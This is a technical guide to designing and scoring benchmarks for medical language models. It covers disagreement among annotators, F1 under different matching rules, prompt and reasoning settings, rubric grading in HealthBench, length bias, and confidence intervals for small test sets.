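Accepting several answers is fairer when more than one is defensible, but it makes guessing easier. If two of five options count as correct, a random guess is right 40% of the time instead of 20%. The test builder can instead give each answer credit in proportion to the number of practitioners who chose it. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) recommends a similar approach, scoring against probabilities rather than a single label. If three of five practitioners choose spleen qi deficiency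 and two choose qi and yin deficiency, those answers earn 0.6 and 0.4 points. The best possible score on that case is then 0.6, so the tester has to report the maximum possible score for the whole test.

If the benchmark keeps a single reference answer, readers need to see how often practitioners agree with each other alongside the model's score. When practitioners agree on the syndrome in 57% of cases, a model that matches the recorded syndrome in 55% is stronger than its score alone suggests. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) turns this comparison into a ratio, which exceeds 1 when the model is closer to the average expert than the experts are to each other. Readers also need the raw figures, because matching experts who rarely agree is a low standard.

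Dropping disputed cases gives the cleanest reference answers. *LLMEval-Med* (2025), for example, includes a subset of items that every reviewing physician had approved. But the cases that remain are easier. In *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye et al. (2024) found that an AI system for skin conditions included the reference diagnosis in its first three suggestions in 82% of cases on which three dermatologists had agreed, and in 63% of those on which all three differed. The three dermatologists agreed on fewer than half of the cases, so dropping the rest would have removed most of the test, including the patients for whom a doctor might most want a second opinion.

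Elangovan and colleagues recommend keeping such cases and reporting a separate score for each level of agreement. The diabetes clinic could have three doctors answer each question independently, then score the chatbot separately on the questions where the doctors agreed and on the rest. Doctors who disagree about the best advice may still agree about what would be dangerous, and the clinic can check that the chatbot avoids it.

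## Testing the extraction of medical terms from text

Doctors who agree about a patient can still disagree about which words name the symptom. In "mild pain in the left knee", one might mark "pain", another "mild pain" and a third the whole phrase. An extraction test therefore needs written rules for marking terms as well as medical knowledge, and its scores depend on how strictly the tester applies those rules.

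### Building the reference answers

*PrionNER* (Dao, Ly and colleagues, 2026) describes each step of building such a test for prion diseases, a group of rare and fatal brain diseases. A keyword search of PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, returned 3,414 abstracts, many of them about animals or economics. GPT-5.4 screened the abstracts, and the researchers then checked 1,383 by hand. The model had missed 17 of the 772 relevant abstracts in that set and let through 113 irrelevant ones. That is a good balance for a screen, since people can remove an irrelevant abstract later but may never see a missed one. The team had time to annotate 317 abstracts, marking each term and labelling its type. Abstracts are tidier than hospital notes, so someone who wants to extract terms from notes should build the test from notes.

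Two doctors and a coordinator revised the list of entity types after annotating 20 abstracts. The final list has 31 types in 15 broader groups. Detailed types preserve more information but are harder to tell apart. For example, difficulty swallowing can be a symptom when a patient first sees a doctor but a complication near the end of the disease.

Under the annotation rules, annotators mark the shortest phrase that is still complete. They mark only "61%" in "sensitivity of 61%", and they do not mark "disease duration" as a disease. Some rules changed during the work. For example, the annotators at first left "brain" unmarked and later marked it as an anatomical location. After each such change, annotators have to recheck finished abstracts, so it helps to try the rules on a small sample first.

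Negated findings need their own annotation rule. In "no chest pain; her father had diabetes", chest pain and diabetes are both medical terms, but neither is recorded as the patient's. LingLanMedBench, the large TCM benchmark, uses separate types for positive and negative symptoms. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of case reports with 113 types of term. Some of these types also separate suspected findings from confirmed ones, and the patient from other people. The rules must also state whether "no" is part of the marked term, because "no chest pain" and "chest pain" are different answers under exact matching.

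At least two people should annotate the test texts independently and then settle their differences. PrionNER had one annotator for each of its 247 training abstracts and two for each of its 70 test abstracts. Before the two discussed their disagreements, the F1 between their annotations was 81.8%, with one annotator's terms treated as the reference. F1 is convenient here because kappa also requires a count of the phrases neither annotator marked, and there is no natural way to count them. Dao and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating kappa on the labels of individual words, which gave 0.81.

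Annotation is slow, so a program often proposes terms for experts to correct, as in LingLanMedBench. Experts may then accept a plausible term that they would not have marked themselves, or overlook a term because the program missed it. The reference answers would then share the program's biases, and a model with similar biases would score too high. To measure the effect, the test's builders could have other experts annotate 100 of the texts from scratch and compare the two sets of annotations.

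### Calculating precision, recall and F1

Call an answer a true positive (TP) if it matches a reference term and a false positive (FP) if it matches none. A reference term that no answer matches is a false negative (FN). Then:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Take an invented sentence from a clinical note:

> She reports nausea, severe chest pain and shortness of breath, and takes aspirin.

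Suppose the model returns four terms, all with the right type. The table shows which ones count as correct under three matching rules.

| Reference term | Model's answer | Exact match | One may contain the other | Standard synonyms also accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nausea | nausea | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| chest pain | severe chest pain | No | Yes | Yes |
| shortness of breath | dyspnoea | No | No | Yes |
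| aspirin | aspirin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **F1** | | **0.50** | **0.75** | **1.00** |

Under exact matching there are two true positives, two false positives and two false negatives, so precision, recall and F1 are all 50%. Each near miss counts as both a wrong answer and a missed term. If the model had left out both near misses, its precision would have been 100% and its F1 67%. Exact matching can therefore give a higher score to a model that extracts fewer terms.

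The right scoring rule depends on what the extracted terms are for. A hospital counting breathless patients should accept "dyspnoea", but a diabetes clinic copying prescriptions from letters needs exact boundaries, because "metformin" omits the dose in "metformin 500 mg". Reporting both a strict and a tolerant score shows how much of a model's error comes from wording.

The choice between exact and fuzzy matching can even reverse a comparison. Tong, Smirnova and colleagues (2024), in *Utilizing Large Language Models for Named Entity Recognition in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with four BERT models, an older and much smaller kind of language model. Without any training on the task, the models looked for six types of term in 48 abstracts about traditional Chinese medicine and COVID-19. Under exact matching, a BERT model had the highest F1 on five of the six types.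 Under fuzzy matching, which accepts similar strings, GPT-4 led on five of the six, and its F1 on formulas and patent medicines rose from 28% to 81%. The BERT models copied their answers from the text, while GPT-4 wrote its own and often changed the wording. The reversal is more instructive than the ranking, because all of these models are now outdated and none exceeded an F1 of 28% under exact matching.

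Fuzzy matching can also count wrong terms as correct. Tong and colleagues counted two strings as a match if they were more than 60% similar. "Hypertension" and "hypotension" are over 80% similar by their measure, so the term for high blood pressure would match the term for low blood pressure. A list of accepted synonyms takes longer to prepare but avoids this problem.

Testers also need a rule for repeated terms. In LingLanMedBench, Hua and colleagues count each occurrence, so if "cough" appears three times in a note and the model lists it once, the model gets one match and two misses. Han and colleagues removed repeats within a sentence before scoring, which reduced their marked terms from 15,119 to 12,919.

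### Averaging over entities or documents

There are two common ways to combine the results from many texts. Averaging over entities, or micro-averaging, adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives from all the texts and calculates a single F1. Averaging over documents calculates an F1 for each text and takes the mean. Suppose a long note has 40 reference terms and the model returns 40 answers, 36 of them correct. A short note has two terms, and the model returns two wrong answers. The F1 is 86% over entities but 45% over documents, because the short note counts as much as the long one.

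Rare types of term have little effect on a score averaged over all terms. PrionNER's test abstracts contain 1,806 terms, only four of which give the sensitivity of a diagnostic test. A model that missed those four and got everything else right would have an F1 of 99.9%. In an average over documents, a rare type affects the score mainly when it appears in a text with few other terms.

To see how a model handles rare types of term, a tester can calculate F1 for each type and average the results, which gives every type equal weight. De Almeida, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical named entity recognition in the Portuguese language*, trained a model called mmBERT to label words in clinical notes under two schemes. The first had a single label for each type of term, and the second had separate labels for a term's first word and the words after it. The F1 over entities was similar, at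 76.5% and 74.4%, but the average over types fell from 71.4% to 42.3%. The F1 over entities alone would not show that the model was much worse at some types under the second scheme.

An average score across types of term is unstable when some types have only a few examples. One model in PrionNER's comparison had a perfect F1 on sensitivity figures, but with only four examples this is little evidence of skill. Han and colleagues limit this problem by averaging only across the 48 types with at least 20 examples in their test set.

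### Extraction in LingLanMedBench

LingLanMedBench tests extraction on 2,000 samples from modern clinical records and 2,000 from classical texts. It scores answers by exact match and averages the scores over samples. The table shows the F1 scores of seven of the 14 models.

| Model | Modern records | Classical texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.7% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.2% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.1% | 57.3% |
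| Qwen3-32B | 66.7% | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 60.8% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.0% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 35.2% | 39.0% |

GPT-5 had the highest score on modern records but scored 24 points lower on classical texts, where DeepSeek-V3.1 ranked first. Hua and colleagues suggest that models trained mainly on Chinese were exposed to more historical writing. This may partly explain the gap, but not why GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from the same company, beat GPT-5 by six points on the classical texts.

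Smaller models beat larger ones in several other comparisons. Hua and colleagues attribute this to larger models tidying the wording. They may replace a term with its standard form, merge near-duplicates or add something the text only implies, while smaller models copy the text word for word. These changes would lower a score under exact matching, but the evidence for this explanation is weak. Qwen3-14B beat Qwen3-32B by less than a point on each collection, and the much larger Qwen3-235B beat them both. Rescoring the same answers with a more tolerant rule would test the explanation. If it is right, the larger models should gain more than the smaller ones.

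Qwen3-Next-80B may instead have reasoned for so long that it ran out of room for its list, since the models reasoned before answering and had a limit of 8,192 tokens. Han and colleagues found that such limits matter even for models that do not reason first. When they raised the limit from 900 tokens to at least 2,600, the F1 of their trained models rose by 5 to 9 points, mostly because fewer lists were cut off.

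It is also unclear how many terms a typical sample contains. Hua and colleagues report 11,886 terms in the modern records and 19,876 in the classical texts, or about six and ten per sample, but they also write that most samples contain 30 to 50. If most of the 4,000 samples had at least 30 terms, the total would exceed 60,000, nearly twice the number reported. The two figures may be counts of different things. The number of terms per sample matters because missing one term lowers F1 by about nine points in a sample with six terms, but by only about one point in a sample with 40.

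Exam scores are a poor guide to how well a model extracts medical terms. BianCang-14B, the TCM model that scored 91.2% on the licensing questions, had an F1 of 29.5% on modern records. Qwen3-14B scored slightly lower on the exam, at 87.6%, but its F1 on those records was more than twice as high.

### Where smaller trained models still win

On standard biomedical tests, small models trained on the task still beat much larger general-purpose ones. In *Benchmarking GPT-5 for biomedical natural language processing*, Hou, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on two collections of PubMed abstracts, NCBI-Disease for diseases and BC5CDR-Chemical for drugs and other chemicals. On NCBI-Disease, GPT-5 had an F1 of 69.1% under exact matching after seeing five examples, while the best published system, a specialised model trained on the collection's annotated texts, had 90.9%. General-purpose models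 are improving, as GPT-4 had reached 59.9% in *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

Large models do much better when they receive the same kind of training, known as fine-tuning. In *Enhancing Biomedical Named Entity Recognition via Multiple Programming Languages Instruction Tuning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with eight billion parameters to write its answers as code in three programming languages. They kept a term if at least two of the three versions included it. The table compares small and large fine-tuned models with large models without fine-tuning.

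| Test | Small model, fine-tuned | Large model, no fine-tuning | Large model, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-Disease | 90.9% | 69.1% (GPT-5) | 88.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| BC5CDR-Chemical | 95.0% | 88.6% (GPT-5) | 93.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| PrionNER, 15 broad types | 81.6% | 71.4% (Gemma 4 31B) | Not tested |
| Portuguese clinical notes | 76.5% | 69.1% (GPT-5) | Not tested |
| Japanese case reports, tolerant matching | 84.1% | 33.7% (MedGemma 27B) | 91.4% (Llama 3.3 70B) |

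The rows come from different studies, so only comparisons within a row are useful. The Portuguese result slightly favours the small model, because de Almeida and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave it the highest F1, which cannot be done with GPT-5's written answers. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 64.9% on PrionNER, lower than Gemma 4's. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, which may have narrowed the gap.

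Fine-tuning seems to matter more than size. It teaches a model the annotators' conventions, such as whether to include "severe" when marking a symptom, which a model without fine-tuning has to infer from the prompt. A fine-tuned large model can also outperform a small one. In *Leveraging large language models for rare disease named entity recognition*, a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 83.7% on rare diseases, compared with 70.4% for BioClinicalBERT, a small medical model. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini scored 70.2% from instructions alone and 77.6% when the prompt also contained worked examples.

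A team with a few hundred annotated texts should therefore include a small fine-tuned model in its comparison, because it may be good enough and is cheaper to run. GPT-5 took almost two minutes per Portuguese note at medium reasoning effort and cost about $84 per thousand notes. The BERT models ran on a single desktop computer, so the notes could stay on site.

The best small models may already be close to the highest score that is meaningful on such a test. PubMedBERT's 81.6% on PrionNER is almost the same as the F1 between the two annotators, so a higher score might reflect a closer fit to their habits more than more accurate extraction. That result covers only terms that do not overlap and have no gaps. The term "weakness of the legs" has a gap when it appears in "weakness of the arms and legs". W2NER, a fine-tuned model that can handle such cases, found only 15% of the terms in PrionNER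 that overlap or have gaps, and GPT-5.4 found 10%.

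## Running the model and scoring its answers

Two testers can give the same model the same questions and report different scores. They may word the prompt differently, let the model write more or less, allow it to reason or search first, or mark its replies by different rules. The two largest tests of traditional Chinese medicine described above made very different choices:

| Setting | TCMQA | LingLanMedBench |
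|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 | 0.6 |
| Longest reply | 16 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| Reasoning before the answer | No room for it | On, where the model supports it |

Each protocol suits some purpose, but a score from one is not comparable with a score from the other.

### Prompts, worked examples and earlier messages

A prompt can raise a model's score by telling the model to do things the test gives points for. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which covers a medical model based on Google's Gemma 4, describes a prompt that tells a model to point out missing information and check the request for mistakes. All four models tested scored higher with the prompt than without it on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations that physicians wrote while testing a chat assistant. Using the prompt for only some of the models in a comparison would favour those models.

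Worked examples are sample questions with answers that show a model the task and the expected answer format. In the rare-disease extraction test mentioned earlier, they raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 by seven points. They probably help most when a model can answer the medical questions but not in the expected format, so using them can change how models rank. LingLanMedBench tested models without worked examples.

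The model also needs the earlier messages in a conversation. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, tested a system from their company, TietAI, on HealthBench Professional. In 115 of the 525 conversations, the user sends a follow-up, such as asking for a table of permitted foods after a question about a diet. Their test program at first sent only the last message, so the system had to write the table without the earlier question about the diet. Sending the whole conversation raised the overall score from 61.0% to 66.0%. Scores on the other 410 conversations hardly changed, so scores on these 115 must have risen by about 23 points on average.

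### Temperature, answer length and reasoning

A model writes one token at a time, after calculating a probability for every possible next token. The temperature controls how strongly it favours the most probable one. If two tokens have probabilities p₁ and p₂ at temperature 1, the ratio of their probabilities at temperature T is (p₁/p₂)^(1/T). For example, a model that gives option B a probability of 60% and option C 40% at temperature 1 will answer B in 60% of runs at that temperature, in 66% at 0.6, and in every run at 0.

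If a model's probabilities are roughly right, always choosing the most probable option gives more correct answers on average, so a model tested at temperature 1 may be at a disadvantage against one tested at 0. The effect is harder to predict when the model reasons before answering. KMed-31B's developers used each provider's default settings for the other models in their comparison. This tests the models as most customers receive them, but not under equal conditions.

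A limit on reply length matters most for models that produce long reasoning. If a model is right on 90% of the questions it finishes, but the limit cuts off 8% of its replies before the answer, its score falls to 83%. Hua and colleagues ran the GPT models on LingLanMedBench at medium reasoning effort because at high effort they often exceeded 8,192 tokens. This kept many answers from being cut off, but the results do not show how well GPT-5 performs at high effort, and it might have ranked better with a higher limit. A hospital that needs quick, cheap answers might still prefer the lower limit.

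Switching reasoning on or off can change scores and rankings. The table shows scores from the *KMed-31B Technical Report* with reasoning off and on. HealthBench Hard is a set of 1,000 difficult health conversations.

| Model | MedQA | MedXpertQA | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 84.7 → 95.2 | 30.0 → 51.4 | 21.3 → 23.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.1 → 94.4 | 53.9 → 58.6 | 23.0 → 23.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.8 → 96.4 | 52.6 → 59.5 | 38.6 → 36.1 |
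| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9 → 96.3 | 60.5 → 62.3 | 38.3 → 42.3 |

On MedQA, GLM-5.2 scored eight points below Gemma without reasoning but slightly above it with reasoning. On HealthBench Hard, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were almost level without reasoning, but Claude led by six points with reasoning. TCMQA limits answers to 16 tokens, so it measures what a model can answer immediately. Its scores may be a poor guide to models that people normally use with reasoning on.

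### Access to search

A model with access to search can look up facts it does not know, so its score does not measure only what it learned in training. Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system, which can search the web and medical databases, scored 62.7% on HealthBench Professional, compared with 48.1% for GPT-5.4 on its own. The system also uses different underlying models and several stages of checking, so the 15-point gap does not isolate the effect of search. Measuring that effect requires running one model with and without search, and blocking websites that carry the test's answers.

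Testers often cannot control these settings in a finished product. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared ten systems on questions that included interpreting laboratory reports. They used OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, through its website and most of the others through APIs. OpenEvidence scored highest on the laboratory reports, but the study cannot show how much of its lead came from the different testing conditions.

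### Reading the answer from text or from probabilities

Huang and colleagues read each TCMQA answer in two ways. In the first, a program scans the reply for the letters A to E. If it followed this rule literally, it would count "Answer: C" as a choice of both A and C, because "Answer" starts with a capital A. Models that reply in English would be most likely to lose points this way.

The second method ignores the reply and compares the probabilities the model gave to each of the five letters as the first token. If a model starts with "The patient has spleen qi deficiency" and reaches the limit before naming an option, the text contains no answer, but the second method still records the most probable letter. A model that scores well with this method but badly with the first has a formatting problem. One that scores badly with both probably does not know the answer, or could not find it without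 reasoning. TCMQA's published accuracy figures come from the text, so any formatting failures affect them.

The gap between the two most probable letters also roughly measures the model's confidence. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy rose as the gap widened in every model family they tested, but the same gap corresponded to different levels of accuracy in different families.

Reading probabilities also has limits. It captures the model's choice before any written reasoning, and it produces only one letter, so it fails every question with several correct options. The probabilities are also unavailable for many commercial models. For most current models, testers have to read the answer from the text of the reply. They should count the replies their program could not read and check a sample by hand.

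### Questions with several correct options

On TCMQA's questions with several correct options, scores depend heavily on the scoring rule. If the correct options are A, B, C and D and a model chooses A, C and D, it scores 0 under exact match but 86% under F1, because its precision is 100% and its recall is 75%. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Exact match | F1 | Options chosen on average |
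|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.0% | 90.1% | 3.40 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3% | 87.7% | 3.84 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.1% | 77.8% | 3.82 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 12.1% | 73.6% | 3.61 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 4.9% | 51.4% | 1.84 |

Qwen2.5-14B usually found most of the right options, which its score of 55.0% doesn't show. But a high F1 is easy to get on these questions, because on average 3.5 of the five options are correct. A program that always chose all five would have an F1 of about 80%, higher than Gemma-3-12B's.

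Both measures also depend on whether a model chooses about the right number of options. Qwen3.5-2B answered 53.8% of the single-answer questions correctly, about twice OLMo-2-13B's 27.3%, but it scored lower than OLMo-2-13B on both measures on the multiple-answer questions because it usually chose too few options. A tester should report exact match and F1 together, with the F1 score for choosing every option as a baseline. Exact match is the better main score when one wrong choice could do harm, as in a question about which drugs are safe in pregnancy.

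### Grading free text

Experts can recognise a good answer that the test writers did not anticipate, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. A rubric, a written list of criteria for grading answers, makes their judgements more consistent. For *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on online consultations in China, physicians revised the rubric for each case until they had no more changes to make. They removed criteria that fitted only the original doctor's reply, so that other good answers could score well.

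Criteria work best as yes-or-no questions. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) cites a study in which replacing rating scales with such questions raised the average raw agreement between twelve grading models by 0.45. In an audit of 21 grading models, also cited in the paper, raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

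A language model can apply a rubric to thousands of answers, but the tester first has to check its judgements against those of experts. Zhao and colleagues had three physicians and an automated grader make the same 1,296 yes-or-no judgements. The grader's kappa with the physicians' majority vote was 0.86. When they compared each physician with the other two, using a fourth to settle disagreements, the average kappa was 0.81. The grader's kappa fell to 0.70 on whether an answer had applied medical evidence correctly to the patient. All the answers came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the grader's agreement with physicians may differ for other models' answers.

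### How HealthBench works

HealthBench, released by OpenAI in 2025, is the best-known medical test of this kind. It has 5,000 conversations, some written by people trying to make models fail and others generated artificially. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians helped build the test, which has 48,562 different criteria for scoring replies. The model being tested writes the next reply in each conversation, and another model, originally GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets each criterion.

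Physicians wrote most of the criteria to apply to only one conversation each, and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. For example, saying that antibiotics do not treat viral infections earns 7 points, and recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one loses 8 (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026, *Does the Citation Matter?*). Another 34 criteria apply to many conversations.

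The score for a reply is the total of the points for all the criteria it meets, divided by the total of the positive points available. In this invented example, a woman who takes gliclazide for diabetes feels shaky and has low blood sugar:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to take fast-acting sugar now | +10 | Met | Met |
| Tells her to check her blood sugar again after 15 minutes | +6 | Not met | Met |
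| Suggests telling her doctor | +4 | Not met | Met |
| Tells her to take another gliclazide tablet | −8 | Not met | Met |
| **Score** | | **10/20 = 50%** | **12/20 = 60%** |

Reply B scores higher even though its last piece of advice could lower her blood sugar further. A single reply can have a negative score, but the benchmark averages all replies' scores and sets a negative average to zero. Zhao and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which an answer with any safety-critical error earns no points. The diabetes clinic should do the same for the errors it most fears, or at least count them separately.

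A total score can also hide important omissions. Jiang and colleagues describe a test of five difficult cases in which models met 80–90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32–42% of the criteria most important for safety.

OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's grading against physicians' judgements using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". A grader that guessed at random, choosing "met" as often as the physicians did, would score about 0.5. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 replies and found a macro-F1 of 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and the physicians, compared with 0.681 between one physician and another. GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but neither level of agreement was very high. The check covered only the 34 shared criteria. It does not show how well GPT-4.1 grades criteria written for a single conversation,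 which made up 85% of those Agnoli and colleagues used in their own study.

The score depends partly on which model grades the answers. KMed-31B's developers used GPT-5-mini as the grader and warn that their results are not directly comparable with OpenAI's. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public program for running the test, uses GPT-4o-mini by default. Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system scored 62.7% on HealthBench Professional with GPT-5.4 as the grader and 65.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini may give higher scores in general, or it may give them to this system in particular, which runs on Gemini models.

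### Long answers and confident answers

Longer answers tend to score higher because they have more chances to meet a criterion. When Zhao and colleagues asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers, scores rose by about 5.8 percentage points for every 1,000 extra characters. Some of that gain is deserved because a longer answer can contain more useful advice, but it can also slow down a patient with low blood sugar who needs to know what to do first.

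One way to correct for length is to subtract points from long answers and add them to short ones. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* uses this formula for HealthBench Hard:

adjusted score = score − 7.84 × (characters − 2,000) / 1,000

Without reasoning, KMed-31B scored 41.9, GPT-5.6 Sol 38.6 and Claude Opus 5 38.3. After an adjustment for answer length, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41.2, Claude Opus 5 32.0 and KMed-31B 25.3. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 1,700. Testers choose the size of the length penalty, so they should report both scores and the average length.

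Training on rubrics can make the problem worse. KMed-31B's developers found that rewarding a model for each criterion separately during training, instead of giving one overall rating, made its answers about twice as long. Its score on HealthBench Hard was higher (56.2 compared with 50.5), but its adjusted score was much lower (3.8 compared with 31.9).

Less is known about whether graders favour confident answers. A tester can check this by rewriting 100 answers to sound more certain, without changing the advice, and having the grader score both versions. An unbiased grader should not score the confident versions higher, and should score them lower where the rubric requires the model to admit uncertainty.

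### Settings to report

Zhao and colleagues followed two published reporting guidelines, TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLAIM-GEN. Whichever guideline a tester follows, other people need at least the following details to repeat the test:

- the exact model version, the dates of the test, and whether the tester used a website or a programming interface
- the full prompt, including its language, any worked examples and any earlier messages
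- the temperature, other sampling settings and number of runs
- the maximum length of a reply, the reasoning effort, and how many replies were empty or cut off
- any search or other tools, and any websites the tester blocked
- how the program found the answer, and how many replies it could not read
- the scoring rule, including partial credit and penalties for dangerous errors
- for free text, the rubric, the grader's version and prompt, its kappa with experts, and the average length of each model's answers

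## Calculating how uncertain a score is on a small test set

Two testers who use the same settings can still get different scores if they choose different questions. Suppose the diabetes clinic writes 60 questions and its chatbot answers 48 correctly. On another 60 questions about the same topics, it might have answered 45 or 51 correctly. The clinic wants to know the chatbot's true accuracy, which is the share of all possible questions of this kind that it would answer correctly, and 80% is only an estimate of that. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends treating every test as a sample from a much larger, unseen collection of questions.

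### The standard error of an accuracy

If a model's true accuracy is p, its score on a randomly chosen question is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The average score is p, and the variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

When questions are independent, their variances add up, so the number of correct answers out of n has a variance of np(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of the result:

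standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

It measures how far a score typically falls from the true accuracy. In a large test, about 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, so the usual 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. At an accuracy of 80%, the margins are:

| Items | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±14.3 |
| 60 | ±10.1 |
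| 100 | ±7.8 |
| 300 | ±4.5 |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 |
| 2,000 | ±1.8 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

The formula applies only to items scored 0 or 1. For rubric scores or per-document F1 scores, the tester should divide the standard deviation of the item scores by √n. Miller points out that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models used p(1 − p) for fractional scores too, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

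### Better intervals for small tests and extreme scores

The usual formula uses the observed score in place of the unknown p, which makes it unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a model answers 30 out of 30 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. But a model with a true accuracy of 88.4% would answer all 30 correctly 2.5% of the time (0.884³⁰ = 0.025). The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, therefore runs from about 88% to 100%.

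Published results can have a milder form of this problem. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (Liu, Okuhara and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on 793 questions from the Japanese national medical licensing exam. GPT-5 answered 59 of the 62 difficult questions from the 2025 exam correctly, and the paper gives an interval of 89.8% to 100.0%. The formula's upper limit is 100.5%, which is impossible. Even 100% is too high, because a model with a true accuracy of 100% would not have missed three questions.

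The Wilson interval avoids these problems. It contains every value of p for which the observed score is within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that p instead of from the score. If p̂ is the observed score and z is 1.96, its limits are:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For the clinic's 48 correct answers out of 60, this works out as:

(0.8 + 0.032 ± 0.106) / 1.064 = 0.682 and 0.882

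The chatbot's true accuracy is therefore plausibly between 68% and 88%. The usual formula gives a similar range, 70% to 90%, because 80% is not near 0% or 100%. For GPT-5's score of 59 out of 62, the Wilson interval is 87% to 98%.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how often each kind of interval contains the true accuracy. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the usual formula for large samples. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100% and simulated 200 tests for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by repeatedly resampling the test's own questions at random, were also too narrow. Wilson intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the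 time, while exact intervals were wider than necessary.

The failure is worse for strong models, which now often score above 95% on medical exams. If a model's true accuracy is 96%, the usual interval contains that value in about 91% of 100-question tests but only about 70% of 30-question tests. In 29% of the 30-question tests, the model answers every question correctly, so the interval has zero width.

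Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. The two are almost identical for a score of 48 out of 60. Miller recommends the usual formula, but the choice matters only for small tests, since all three methods give nearly the same interval when there are thousands of questions. The Wilson interval is hardly more work to calculate, so there is little reason to use anything else for a single accuracy.

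### Questions that share a case

All these intervals assume that questions are independent. In the TCM licensing exam, some questions share a patient history and others share a list of options, as Yu and colleagues describe. A model that misunderstands the history may get every question about that patient wrong, so three questions about one patient provide less information than three about different patients.

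Suppose each case has m questions, and the correlation between the scores on any two of them is ρ. The variance of a case's total is then the sum of m separate variances plus m(m − 1) terms for the pairs, each of which is ρ times as large. Compared with independent questions, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For 300 questions, three from each of 100 cases, with a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6. The test is as precise as one with 300/1.6, or about 188, independent questions, and the margin at 80% accuracy rises from 4.5 to 5.7 points. If ρ were 1, the test would be as precise as one with 100 independent questions.

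MGSM is a test of 250 school mathematics problems that each appear in ten languages. Miller found that accounting for the shared problems made the standard error 1.9 times as large, so the 2,500 questions gave only about as much precision as 700 independent ones. A medical test that translates each question into several languages would be affected in the same way.

Questions generated from the same template are also related. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports that scores on 100 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only ten. If the diabetes clinic generates ten versions of each question by changing the patient's age and dose, it should expect a similar effect.

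To allow for shared cases, the tester calculates how far each question's score is from the test average and adds up these differences within each case. The tester then squares the case totals, adds them together, takes the square root and divides by n to get the clustered standard error. The tester can instead redraw whole cases at random, with all their questions, and see how much the score changes. Hou and Hu do this 10,000 times for TCM-DiagCommit, whose 23,842 rows come from 1,834 cases. With 13 rows per case, treating the rows as independent could make the interval up to 3.6 (√13) times too narrow.

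Neither method works well with only a few groups. When Qiu redrew whole templates from a test with ten of them, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. This rose to 93% when Qiu estimated ρ from a separate set of questions and widened the ordinary interval to match. A tester with few cases can do the same by estimating ρ from earlier models' results on similar questions.

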